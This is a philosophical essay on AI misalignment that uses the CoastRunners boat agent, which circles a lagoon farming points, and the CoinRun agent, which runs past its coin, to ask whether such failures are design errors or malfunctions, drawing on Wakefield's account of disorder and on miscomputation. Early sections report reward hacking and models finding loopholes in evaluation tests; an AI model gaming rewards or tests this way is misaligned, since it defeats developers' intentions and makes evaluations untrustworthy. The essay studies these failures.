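# Specification Error and Malfunction in AI Misalignment

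## How an AI system acquires a goal, and where this can go wrong

AI misalignment is a conflict between what an AI system tends to do and what people intend it to do. It differs from incompetence, because a misaligned system can be very good at something, such as steering through a video game, and use that skill to produce an outcome nobody asked for. Researchers trace most cases to one of two origins. The builders may specify the wrong objective, which the system then pursues as written, or they may specify the right objective and training may still produce a system with a different goal. The first looks like the designer's mistake, while the second looks more like a malfunction of the system. Whether that distinction holds depends on how a machine acquires a goal.

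### From intention to behaviour

Developers train a modern AI system rather than program it rule by rule. They usually choose an objective function, which scores how well the system is doing, and a learning algorithm, which adjusts the system to improve the score (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*). The system is normally a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these parameters bit by bit. If the trained network has a goal, it is a by-product of which parameter values happened to score well, because developers do not write a goal into the network directly.

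The people who build or deploy an AI system begin with an intention, which is what they want the system to do. Intentions are usually somewhat vague, so someone has to turn them into a specification, a stated or coded version that includes a formula for scoring. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the score is a reward, a number the program receives after it acts. The program is called the agent, and its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the training objective, which is the reward the agent collects only in the particular situations it meets during training, known as its training data. If the resulting policy steers reliably toward some outcome, both in training and in new situations, that outcome is the learned goal. The agent's behaviour then depends on its learned goal, its skill and its surroundings.

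Failures can occur at each step between what designers intend and what an AI system does. A specification error is a mismatch between what the designers intended and what they specified, so the system can satisfy the specification without doing what they wanted. Researchers often call the resulting behaviour specification gaming or reward hacking. A learned-goal divergence is a mismatch between the specification and the goal the system learns. The standard case is known in the technical literature as goal misgeneralisation. A capability failure occurs when an agent has a good goal but lacks the skill or knowledge to reach it.

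Learned-goal divergence can occur even when the reward is correct throughout, as a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues shows. An agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so the agent gets the same reward whether it has learned to reach a door or to reach something red. Only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would reveal which goal it had learned.

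*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes training as a search through a family of functions $f_\theta$, one for each setting $\theta$ of the parameters. A scoring function $s(f_\theta, D_{\text{train}})$ ranks them using only the training data. Two settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ can both score well on $D_{\text{train}}$ but behave quite differently on new data $D_{\text{test}}$, which is called underspecification. Which one training produces then depends on inductive bias, the built-in tendency of the network and the algorithm to favor some solutions over others, and on chance, such as the random initial values of the parameters.

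Shah and colleagues use a single agent to show the difference between a wrong goal and a lack of skill. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, earning reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. During training, it is led by a partner bot that follows the correct order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they instead swapped the partner for a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated as well as ever but followed the bot and was penalised repeatedly, even though its past rewards were part of its input. It had kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal. Its final reward was far below zero, much worse than that of an agent acting at random, which usually ends up with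 0 or 1.

Shah and colleagues reserve the term goal misgeneralisation for systems that could do the intended task in the new setting. Their provisional test is whether a little extra tuning would get the system to do it well. They infer the goal from the system's behaviour and do not require the network to contain a representation of a goal, or anything like a desire. Attributing a learned goal in this sense is a fairly modest claim, and this sense fits the two cases that follow.

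### The boat

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes an odd result from training an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and trained the agent on the score.

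The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets, where it drove in a wide circle and knocked them over repeatedly, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

OpenAI attributed the behavior to a misspecified reward function, and it is hard to fault the agent by the only standard that training applied to it. DeepMind (2020) later gave a more technical explanation. Points for targets act as a shaping reward, which is given for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn than it would be with a single reward at the end. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that every state $x$ of the game has a value $\Phi(x)$ and a move from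 $x$ to $x'$ earns only the difference, $\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$ (leaving aside any discount for later rewards). A boat that returns to where it started would then earn nothing overall, because the gains and losses cancel. The targets in the lagoon gave new points on every lap, so going in circles was the better policy under that score.

DeepMind describes the targets as if someone had supplied them to help train the agent, but according to OpenAI the points came with the game and OpenAI adopted them. This small difference affects whose mistake it was. The game's makers wrote the score for human players, who mostly want to race anyway, and it may have worked well enough for them. OpenAI made the error when it used the same score as the entire statement of what it wanted. The remedies OpenAI then suggested (imitating human players, having people grade episodes, and inferring a "common sense" reward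 from many similar games) are all ways to state the intention better, rather than repairs to a faulty agent.

### The coin

The coin agent comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in the style of *Sonic*. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. The level ends when the character dies by hitting an obstacle, when it gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The coin is the only source of reward.

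Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied what an agent learns when the coin it is rewarded for collecting is always in the same place. They trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, with only the pixels on the screen as input. The coin was worth 10 points and everything else was worth nothing. In every training level, the coin was next to the wall at the right-hand end. The researchers wanted an agent that collects coins and rewarded it for collecting coins, so the reward matched the intended goal, unlike in CoastRunners.

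The trained agent reached the coin reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random, reachable places, the agent still navigated the levels competently, but it generally went straight past the coin to the end. Agents that started training from different random numbers did the same.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and found that their agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. A policy of moving right with random jumps got it in 55.50 percent, because a randomly placed coin often lies in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.63 points plausibly come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. In one level the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. (They were promoting their own company's remedy, which looks better when the standard agent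 is weak, but their finding agrees with the original.) Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline, also found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy blind to it would, so "move right" may not fully describe what the agent learned.

"Move right" describes the agent's behaviour better than "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through, and all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The training method pairs an actor, which chooses the moves, with a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The actor tended to move right, but the critic's estimates were highest just before the end wall. The presence of a coin made no significant difference to those estimates, so the critic had not learned to value the coin either.

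The researchers then varied the training levels while keeping the reward rule the same. When they placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the levels, the resulting agent went for the coin far more often in testing, and more randomisation helped further.

Armstrong and colleagues give a compact definition of what happened. Let $R$ be the intended reward and $R'$ some other reward, and write $\pi^R$ for a policy that maximises $R$. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the training environments and $\mathcal{E}'$ the new ones. An agent with policy $\pi$ undergoes goal misgeneralisation if there is an $R'$ such that

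$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}} \quad\text{and}\quad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

Here $R$ rewards getting the coin and $R'$ rewards reaching the right-hand end. The two are equivalent in training, but they differ once the coin is moved, and the agent then behaves like a maximiser of $R'$.

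Langosco and colleagues also distinguish goal misgeneralization from a misspecified reward by looking at the agent's score on the reward that trained it. The boat's reward was misspecified, since the boat outscored human players while doing the wrong thing. The coin agent had misgeneralized, since it scored badly on its own training reward once the coin was moved.

### What researchers call these failures

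The older names "outer" and "inner" misalignment come from Hubinger and colleagues. They called the gap between what the programmers intended and the training objective the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the training objective and the trained system's own objective the inner alignment problem. They applied the inner label only to systems that internally represent an objective and search for options that score well on it. Shah and colleagues dropped this condition.

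Policy documents tend to use newer terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, uses "goal misspecification" for cases where the stated objective is "an imperfect proxy for the developer's intended goal". It defines goal misgeneralisation as "a training failure" in which a system "learns a goal consistent with its training data but generalises incorrectly to new data", and gives the coin agent as its example. Both agents are old, but the problems are current. According to the same report, newer models have become better at finding loopholes in the tests meant to evaluate them.

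These terms differ on whether the system itself is at fault. A "training failure" is a failure of the process, and the product may or may not be defective. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that the system "correctly follows an objective" in training and then applies it in unintended ways elsewhere, which suggests that nothing went wrong until the surroundings changed. Yet Bengio and colleagues discuss loss of control, the danger they most closely connect with misalignment, under malfunctions, and they define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. By that definition, both agents malfunctioned, and so does any product built to a bad plan.

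Other writers put more emphasis on design. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe accidents that may emerge from "poor design", and Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe misaligned systems as working "exactly as programmed". The second description fits the boat much better than the coin agent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes both failures to the specification, which is incorrect in one case and incomplete in the other, but in the same passage also calls them properties of the AI system itself.

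### Broken, or badly designed

A thing's function is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to what it happens to do. An electric kettle's function is to boil water, though it also hums and steams up the window. Its parts have functions too. The switch, for example, is there to cut the power when steam reaches it. If the metal strip inside one kettle's switch corrodes and the kettle boils dry, that is a dysfunction, because a part fails to perform its function. If instead the manufacturer drew the steam channel too narrow, so that every kettle of that model boils for a minute too long, that is a design flaw, because each kettle matches the plan but the plan is bad. The model is a type, and each individual kettle is a token of that type. As a rough check for household goods, a fault in one token but not the others usually points to a dysfunction, and the same fault in all of them usually points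 to a design flaw.

The check for whether a fault appears in every copy is difficult to apply to trained agents, because copies of a finished network are identical and share every fault. One could instead treat the training recipe as the type and each network it produces as a token. Langosco and colleagues got the same rightward run when they trained from several starting points, so by this test the coin agent resembles the kettle with the narrow channel, whose fault lay in its design. But the recipe rewarded only collecting coins, and the agent runs past them, which looks more like a malfunction, as with the switch that does not switch. The boat, by contrast, did what its reward specified better than people do, but was useless in a race.

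Are the boat and the coin agent broken, or only badly designed? To call either one dysfunctional, we need to know what its function was and where that function came from. Possible sources include the builders' intention, the reward and the training process, and these do not all imply the same function. Psychiatry has an older version of this problem, and Jerome Wakefield's account of mental disorder is the best-known attempt to settle it by appeal to design.

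## What a design-based account of disorder requires

Jerome Wakefield set out his harmful dysfunction analysis in two 1992 papers, *The Concept of Mental Disorder* and *Disorder as harmful dysfunction*. The analysis covers disorders of the body as well as the mind. On this view, a person has a disorder if something inside them fails to do what natural selection designed it to do and the failure harms them. Wakefield treats dysfunction as a question of biological fact and harm as a value judgement.

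### Dysfunction and harm

Fagerberg (2023), in *Medical Disorder Is Not a Black Box Essentialist Concept*, quotes the 1992 wording, which defines a dysfunction as the "inability of some internal mechanism to perform its natural function". A mechanism's natural function is an effect that helps explain, in evolutionary terms, why the mechanism exists and has the structure it does. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is their natural function, because the noise didn't help our ancestors survive.

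Functions of this kind are etiological, meaning they depend on a thing's history and not on its current usefulness. Garson, in *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*, points out that a nose has the function of helping us breathe but not of holding up glasses, and that a freckle has no function. Garson, a philosopher, is a useful critic because he accepts this theory of function but rejects Wakefield's account of disorder. He adds that a part can fail completely or work at too low a rate. The threshold for "too low" is vague, but he thinks most concepts are that vague.

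The dysfunction need not be where the symptoms are. Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, argues that a cold involves dysfunction even though sneezing, fever and mucus are defences that natural selection favoured. He locates the dysfunction in the cells that the virus has taken over to copy itself, and treats the symptoms as a working response to it.

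Dysfunction and harm can occur together or separately, which gives four combinations. Only one of them is a disorder.

| Dysfunction? | Harm to the person? | Disorder? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Blindness from birth |
| Yes | No | No | Complete left–right reversal of the inner organs, all of which work normally |
| No | Yes | No | Distress after losing a job |
| No | No | No | Having one common blood type rather than another |

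In people with reversed organs, every organ does its job, so Wakefield locates the dysfunction in the cause of the reversal. Tiny moving hairs called cilia help to set left and right in the early embryo, and in these people they failed to do so in the usual way. Wakefield's other main example of harmless dysfunction is Mary Mallon, the New York cook known as Typhoid Mary, who infected many people and caused several deaths without falling ill herself. Doctors at the time called her a healthy carrier, and the World Health Organization's classification still lists typhoid carriers separately from people with typhoid. Wakefield concludes that harm to other people does not turn a dysfunction into a disorder. The philosopher Christopher Boorse, who holds that a dysfunction is a disorder even without harm, disputes such examples and continues the argument in Boorse (2024).

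### What the dysfunction condition was meant to prevent

In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in the American South, coined the term "drapetomania" for a supposed disease that made enslaved people run away. Soviet psychiatrists later diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and confined them in hospitals. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. In each case, people with authority disapproved of what someone wanted or did and presented their disapproval as a medical diagnosis.

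A definition of disorder based on values alone cannot rule this out, because the conduct was unwelcome by the standards of the society that made the diagnosis. *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* describes both this risk and the opposite one, that people who neither suffer nor are impaired would become patients if any departure from a scientific norm counted as a disorder. Wakefield's two conditions are supposed to avoid both results.

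A slave's desire to escape is what one would expect from human motives that are working normally, so anyone who calls it a disease has to identify a mechanism that has failed. Cartwright could have asserted such a failure anyway, and the Soviet psychiatrists did assert an illness. But these would be factual claims, which could be false whatever their society valued. The dysfunction condition cannot stop a dishonest doctor, but it lets critics dispute the diagnosis on factual grounds instead of only objecting that they have different values.

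Homosexuality is a less clear case, because the dysfunction condition alone would not have decided whether it is a disorder. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who argued for removing it from the profession's diagnostic manual, never settled whether a dysfunction causes some forms of it. As Wakefield reconstructs it, his argument relied on a change in values. People had come to value sexual relationships more for mutual love and satisfaction than for reproduction. By that standard, same-sex attraction was not harmful in itself, and the harm gay people suffered came from oppression. Wakefield admires Spitzer for avoiding a factual question that nobody could answer.

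### Environmental mismatch

A mechanism can give a bad result without having failed. In Garson's example, a blindfolded person cannot see, but nothing is wrong with their eyes. A dysfunction must therefore have its cause inside the mechanism, as Wakefield and Garson agree.

Environmental mismatch resembles the blindfold case, but on the scale of evolution. A mechanism does what natural selection shaped it to do, but in surroundings where the result is bad. A taste for sugar and fat served people well when both were scarce, but now it helps to cause heart disease. Because the taste still works as it always did, Wakefield does not count it as a dysfunction, however much harm it does, so it cannot by itself be a disorder on his account.

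Critics reply that some recognised mental disorders might turn out to be mismatches. Garson describes a theory of depression that says low mood once made the loser of a contest accept a lower rank instead of fighting on and getting killed. If that explained severe depression, a patient hospitalised with it would have no dysfunction, and Wakefield would have to say that the patient had no disorder. Garson's argument requires only that the theory could be true, and he does not claim that it is. If there could be a disorder without a dysfunction, then dysfunction is not part of what "disorder" means.

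Wakefield replies to Garson's chapter in the same volume, *Defining Mental Disorder* (2021), edited by Luc Faucher and Denis Forest. He predicts that when people find that a supposed disorder involves no dysfunction, "there will be a tendency to reclassify the condition as a nondisorder" (quoted in Fagerberg). He had earlier given the example of fever, which doctors stopped calling a disorder once they understood that it helps the body. Garson is not persuaded, because fever, unlike a mismatch, is good for us. He also observes that researchers who explain psychiatric conditions as mismatches still call them disorders.

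In an experiment, Wakefield and his colleagues gave graduate students in mental health short stories about a teenager with symptoms of conduct disorder, such as aggression. The students tended to say that the teenager had no disorder if the behaviour was a useful response to abuse at home or to local gangs, and that there was a disorder if the story suggested no such use. These results fit Wakefield's account, but they bear only indirectly on mismatch. As Garson notes, the experiment compared useful behaviour with useless behaviour, and none of the stories concerned a response that had once been useful but no longer was.

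Fagerberg finds that counting how people use the word "disorder" is a weaker test of the prediction than it looks. If people keep calling some mismatch a disorder, Wakefield can always say that they must believe, perhaps wrongly, that something inside the patient has failed.

### The gosling and the porcupine

A blindfolded animal can see again once the blindfold comes off, but learning changes the animal itself, and that change remains after its surroundings are different.

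Garson begins with *Daphnia cucullata*, a crustacean about three millimetres long. If it grows up near predators, it detects a chemical they release and grows a helmet-shaped head that makes it difficult to swallow. The helmet requires extra food, slows the animal down and is largely permanent. If the predators then disappear, the animal keeps these disadvantages without needing the protection. Garson calls this a developmental mismatch. The animal followed the rule it had evolved (grow a helmet if there are predators) and was unlucky that its environment changed.

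He thinks some anxiety disorders could arise in the same way. Children who grow up under severe stress are more susceptible to anxiety as adults, and constant vigilance might be a sensible preparation for a dangerous life. If so, an adult who lives safely but worries all the time would resemble the helmeted crustacean, with a real disorder and no dysfunction. This is again an argument from possibility, and the evidence that anxiety after early stress serves this purpose is only suggestive.

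Wakefield's own example is a gosling that imprints on a porcupine and follows porcupines from then on. Newly hatched goslings imprint on the first large object they see moving in a suitable way, normally their mother, and the attachment lasts for life. Garson reports that Wakefield, in papers from 1999 and 2000, concluded that this gosling's disposition to follow the porcupine is a dysfunction. Garson disagrees. He thinks there would be a dysfunction if the porcupine had passed at the right moment, moving in the right way, and the gosling had *failed* to imprint on it.

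This stems from a general difficulty about functions. The heart beats, which circulates blood, which brings nutrients to the cells and keeps the animal alive. Selection favoured the heart for all of these effects, so each has some claim to be its function. If an artery in the brain ruptures, blood no longer circulates properly, even though the heart may still beat normally. The heart may then be dysfunctional if its function is to circulate blood, but not if its function is to beat.

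Garson adopts a solution from the philosopher Karen Neander: a part is dysfunctional only if it cannot perform its most proximal function, the one that comes earliest in the causal chain. The heart's most proximal function is to beat. This fits medical practice, since a surgeon would repair the artery and leave the heart alone. The imprinting mechanism's most proximal function is to attach the gosling to the first large, suitably moving object. The mechanism did this, and only its more distant function, getting the gosling to follow its mother, has gone unfulfilled.

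Garson accuses Wakefield of inconsistency here, because elsewhere Wakefield seems to prefer proximal descriptions too. Wakefield addresses the issue in *Biological Function Hierarchies and Indeterminacy of Dysfunction*, a supplementary reply in *Defining Mental Disorder*.

Wakefield was more cautious about a human case. Richters and Hinshaw (1999), in *The Abduction of Disorder in Psychiatry*, imagined a boy who becomes aggressive in a violent home, where aggression protects him, and who stays aggressive after moving to a kind one. Wakefield considered two answers. Perhaps the boy has no dysfunction, and therefore no disorder. Or perhaps the mechanism that shaped his personality has the function of preparing a child for the wider world, using evidence about that world. In that case the mechanism would have evolved to work in a fairly benign family, so extreme abuse would set the boy's personality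 by accident, and that would be a dysfunction. The second answer holds only if the mechanism has this function, which Wakefield did not claim to know.

Garson treats the crustacean, the gosling and the boy alike, but a difference between them favours Wakefield. The crustacean read its surroundings correctly, and the predators later disappeared. But the porcupine was never the gosling's mother, and the boy's violent home, though real, was a poor sample of the world outside. An accurate reading that goes out of date seems to be bad luck. Storing the wrong content from misleading evidence looks more like a failure, at least if the mechanism's function is to get that content right.

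Even so, the gosling could not tell a porcupine from a goose. To avoid the error, it would have needed a better imprinting mechanism than geese have, and a mechanism is not broken just because it lacks a better design. The same applies to the kettle with the narrow steam channel.

The surgeon's rule does not settle the matter either. Taking away the porcupine would not make the gosling follow geese. That would require changing something in the gosling. One could say that the imprinting mechanism worked but produced a defective attachment. Garson would resist even this, since he describes the attachment as "chronically maladaptive but not dysfunctional". Deciding between him and Wakefield requires knowing whether an acquired disposition has a function of its own or only the mechanism that acquired it does.

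### Is dysfunction a plain fact?

Wakefield's defence against misuse works only if dysfunction is free of values, and Nishi argues in *Harmful Dysfunction and Mental Illness* that it is not. Wakefield says that sadness far out of proportion to a loss suggests a dysfunction, after allowing for the person's culture, personality and reasons for caring about the loss. Nishi argues that "out of proportion" cannot mean statistically unusual, because Wakefield defines dysfunction by evolution, not statistics. It must therefore mean unreasonable, and how reasonable people ought to be is a question of value.

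Nishi adds that irrationality does not distinguish disorders from other states. She borrows the example of a couple in an air raid who freeze under flimsy cover a few metres from a bomb shelter. They are acting irrationally, but nobody thinks they are mentally ill.

Wakefield admits that judgements about disproportionate sadness are speculative and fallible, but denies that they depend on local values. The case for his view is fairly good. If natural selection shaped sadness as a response to loss, then deep sadness without a loss is evidence that the response no longer depends on its trigger, much as a smoke alarm that rings in clean air is probably faulty. Disproportion would then be evidence of dysfunction rather than its definition.

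But this defence assumes that we know what sadness is for, and Nishi's objection is harder to answer on that point. Nobody has a reliable way to identify which mental mechanism has failed in a given condition, or what that mechanism evolved to do. Writing, for example, is too recent for people to have evolved to read, so Wakefield infers that a dyslexic child who cannot learn to read despite good teaching has a failure in some older mechanism that reading uses. The inference is plausible, but he cannot say which mechanism has failed.

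Richters and Hinshaw object more radically that Wakefield idealises natural mental functions. They argue that he treats mental processes too much like other biological processes and overlooks how plastic and open to experience the brain is. But a plastic process can still have a function. The crustacean's rule for growing a helmet is plastic, and its function is to match the body to the danger. Plasticity does make it harder to say whether any particular thing an animal has learned is what it was supposed to learn.

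Values might also enter through the harm condition. De Block and Sholl (2021), in *Harmless Dysfunctions and the Problem of Normal Variation*, examine Wakefield's examples of harmless dysfunction, including fused toes, albinism, and dyslexia in societies without writing. They argue that he implicitly uses harm to distinguish dysfunction from normal variation. If so, his harm and dysfunction conditions are not independent.

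Wakefield's best answer to them is the example of reversed organs. Medical writers called the condition an anomaly long before anyone knew about the cilia, though they agreed that it caused no harm, so their judgement that something had gone wrong evidently did not depend on harm. Even this example is disputable, since Wakefield quotes Boorse as calling the reversal a normal variant, like a blood type.

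### From organisms to artefacts

Wakefield developed his analysis for organisms, so applying it to AI agents goes beyond his argument. Fagerberg's reading of him suggests why the extension might work. She takes him to mean that people who call something a disorder share only a rough idea that something inside has gone wrong in a harmful way. Wakefield treats it as a scientific discovery, not part of that idea, that natural selection sets the standard for organisms. Long before Darwin, people knew that eyes were for seeing, and they can recognise a broken kettle without thinking about evolution.

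Her reading also gives a reason for caution. Wakefield holds that all biological functions share one underlying nature, selection for an effect, whereas a kettle's function comes from someone's plan. "Dysfunction" may therefore mean something slightly different when applied to a kettle. An AI agent has features of both organisms and kettles, because people plan it and trial and error shapes it.

A design-based account must first replace natural selection as the source of function. The designers' intention, the training process or the users' purposes could each take its place. Relying only on what people want would lose much of Wakefield's account, since he would want to know which mechanism had failed and what it had failed to do. The broad definition of malfunction in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has this drawback because it ignores the cause.

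Training is especially hard to place because it could correspond to either of two parts of the biological story. One could compare it with natural selection, since it keeps the changes that score well. The agent's policy would then be like an evolved trait, with functions of its own. Or one could compare training with the gosling's imprinting. The developers, who designed the learning procedure, would then correspond to natural selection, and the training levels to the porcupine. The coin agent saw coins only beside the end wall and learned to run right, just as the gosling saw a porcupine where its mother should have been.

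The dispute between Garson and Wakefield applies to the second comparison. Garson's reasoning would imply that the training procedure did not malfunction, because it performed its proximal function of raising the reward. Wakefield's judgment about the gosling would imply that the learned tendency to run right is a dysfunction.

A design-based account also needs, for artefacts, a counterpart to the environment in which a species evolved. If this is the set of training levels, a level with the coin in the middle falls outside it, and the agent's failure there looks like a mismatch. If it is the set of all levels that the researchers wanted the agent to handle, the same failure happens inside it. The blindfold example does not help much with this choice. Nothing blocked the agent's view of the coin, and its tendency to run past came from the policy itself, but the policy had been adequate until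 someone moved the coin.

A design-based account must also specify where an inner failure could be. The chips that run the coin agent compute correctly, so any dysfunction must be in what they compute. Wakefield allows for something similar in people, since he distinguishes mental dysfunction from brain dysfunction. *Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?* reviews his arguments and considers the analogy with software and hardware. Ordinary software has parts that a programmer wrote for a purpose, but a trained network has no such labelled parts for its goals, and a fault might be spread across many parameters. Wakefield leaves open whether a dysfunction must belong to a specific part or could arise when normal parts interact, and an account of trained networks may well need to allow the second possibility.

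Nishi objects that nobody can recover the evolutionary history of a mental mechanism. This objection has much less force for an artificial agent whose developers recorded the reward, the training levels and the number of steps. But even with the coin agent's full history, it is unclear whether the policy was selected for collecting the coin or for reaching the right-hand end of the level.

Wakefield's harm criterion applies less directly to AI, because he means harm to the individual with the dysfunction, while the usual worry about a misaligned agent is harm to others. An agent could therefore be dysfunctional without having what Wakefield would call a disorder.

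The largest change to Wakefield's account is that a design-based account must allow for specification errors, in which designers want one thing but reward another. OpenAI made this error when it wanted a boat to race but rewarded it for points. His account has no counterpart because it bases function on natural selection, which has no intentions.

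## The view that misalignment is always, or nearly always, a design error

If designers can want one thing and specify another, perhaps every case of misalignment is the designers' mistake rather than a fault in the system. Some philosophers of computing hold nearly the same view of ordinary software. They argue that a program cannot malfunction, because any apparent malfunction is either a hardware fault or a design error. They had hand-written programs in mind, and the argument changes when a program is produced by training.

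### Turing's errors of conclusion

The argument draws on a distinction Turing (1950) made in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, while answering the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes. An error of functioning comes from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how its makers designed it. An error of conclusion can arise only once someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output. A machine that types a false equation has made an error of conclusion, even if all its parts work. Philosophers usually discuss abstract machines, which have no physical parts and so by definition cannot make errors of functioning. An abstract machine can still make errors of conclusion, for example by typing nothing except "0 = 1".

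Turing's less perverse example is a machine that draws conclusions by induction from what it has observed, and he thinks we should expect it to be wrong sometimes. Earlier he remarks that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French, because they have seen too little of the world. The coin agent's experience was similarly narrow.

Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, adapted the distinction and contrasted errors of functioning with errors of design. Even if someone designed Turing's inductive machine as well as anyone knows how, it would still sometimes reach false conclusions. If every error must be either a hardware fault or a design error, these false conclusions have to count as somebody's mistake.

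### Why no copy of a program is worse than the rest

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) gives the most careful version of the argument. It begins by dividing the malfunctions of ordinary artefacts into two kinds. An artefact dysfunctions when it does less than it is supposed to do, and misfunctions when it can do its job but also has some unwanted side effect.

They define dysfunction by comparison with other things of the same type. A token dysfunctions if and only if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one justifiably expects of tokens of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable because it sometimes fails to start the engine. An old, cracked windscreen wiper that leaves streaks is ineffective. But a cheap dart gun that often misses has no dysfunction as long as it hits about as often as other guns of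 its type. One bad result doesn't prove a dysfunction either, because dysfunction depends on what the thing is capable of, and a perfectly good anti-aircraft missile can miss.

Misfunction needs a different comparison. One of their examples is a film camera that takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the user, and another is a gas range that scorches the kitchen floor because the manufacturer fitted no adequate heat shield. A type of artefact misfunctions if it meets three conditions:

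1. Using tokens of the type typically produces the side effect.
2. The side effect gives people a reason not to use them.
3. A comparable type with the same function and without the side effect is possible in principle.

A single token is instead compared with normal tokens of its own type. The comparison is meant to exclude unavoidable effects. All petrol cars pollute, so a petrol car does not misfunction by polluting, though Floridi and colleagues think this could change as clean cars become available at a similar cost.

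Floridi and colleagues prefer to treat "don't burn the user" as a constraint on how a camera does its job, rather than as part of its function. If the function were to take pictures *without burning anyone*, the hot camera would be dysfunctional, but they argue that the list of things a camera should not do has no end. Anyone who writes a reward for an AI agent faces the same endless list. OpenAI's score, for example, included no penalty for the boat catching fire.

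In software, a type is roughly a compiled program, and a token is one copy of it, such as the copy of Skype on someone's laptop. Floridi and colleagues argue that no token can dysfunction, and a little notation shows why. Let $r(t)$ be how reliably a copy $t$ performs its function, and let $E(T)$ be the reliability one may justifiably expect of its type $T$. A dysfunction requires

$$r(t) < E(T).$$

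Identical copies on sound hardware do the same thing, so $r(t_1) = r(t_2) = \dots = \rho$. If the copies' performance also determines what one may expect of the type, then $E(T) = \rho$, and no copy can fall below it. A scratched disc could still corrupt a single copy, but Floridi and colleagues are inclined to attribute that failure to the disc.

Much the same reasoning applies to side effects. In 2008 an update to the online game *EVE Online* used a file called boot.ini, the same name as a file that Windows needed to start. Thousands of computers would not start after their owners installed the update. Every copy of the update had this fault, so there was no normal copy to compare the others with. Floridi and colleagues conclude that the engineers had made a design error and that the copies did not misfunction.

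A whole type of software can misfunction, but only by comparison with a better type. Suppose a version of Microsoft Word restarts whenever someone types in English, switches to a right-to-left language such as Hebrew and then indents the text. If a rival word processor handles these steps correctly, Word misfunctions by comparison. If Word were the only word processor, one could still compare it with a possible program that meets the same general specification. Floridi and colleagues call this a loose sense of malfunction and doubt that it is genuine, because the problem can always be traced to the design or the specification.

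Floridi and colleagues test their view on a program meant to multiply two numbers. The programmer mistakenly writes $x + y$ instead of $x \times y$, so every copy adds. They say that we should judge a copy of this program as an adder, and that it has not malfunctioned because it adds correctly.

This is hard to accept if you have just bought the program and it gives seven for three times four, because you were surely justified in expecting twelve. The step from $\rho$ to $E(T)$ works only if a type's actual performance determines what people are justified in expecting of it. Floridi and colleagues put off analysing justified expectation, although their conclusion depends on it.

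They also concede, awkwardly for their view, that if every camera of some model failed to take pictures, one could call the model dysfunctional compared with the more general type "camera". By the same reasoning, the program that adds is a dysfunctional member of the type "multiplication program". They use a wider type to show that Word has a bad side effect, but refuse to use one to show that a program fails at its job. Their reason is that the failure comes from the design, but this is equally true of the side effect.

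### Following the wrong rule correctly

In *Mechanistic miscomputation*, a reply to Fresco and Primiero, Dewhurst (2014) reached a similar conclusion by considering what computing is. He argued that a programmer's mistake cannot make a computing machine miscompute if the machine is physically working correctly.

Dewhurst (2020) spells out the reasoning in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, starting from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation. On this account, a computer is a mechanism that transforms strings of digits according to a rule. It responds only to its physical structure, which includes the program in its memory, and not to what the programmer wanted. Dewhurst concludes that we should judge it by the rule it actually contains. A computer running the faulty multiplication program contains a rule for adding and follows it.

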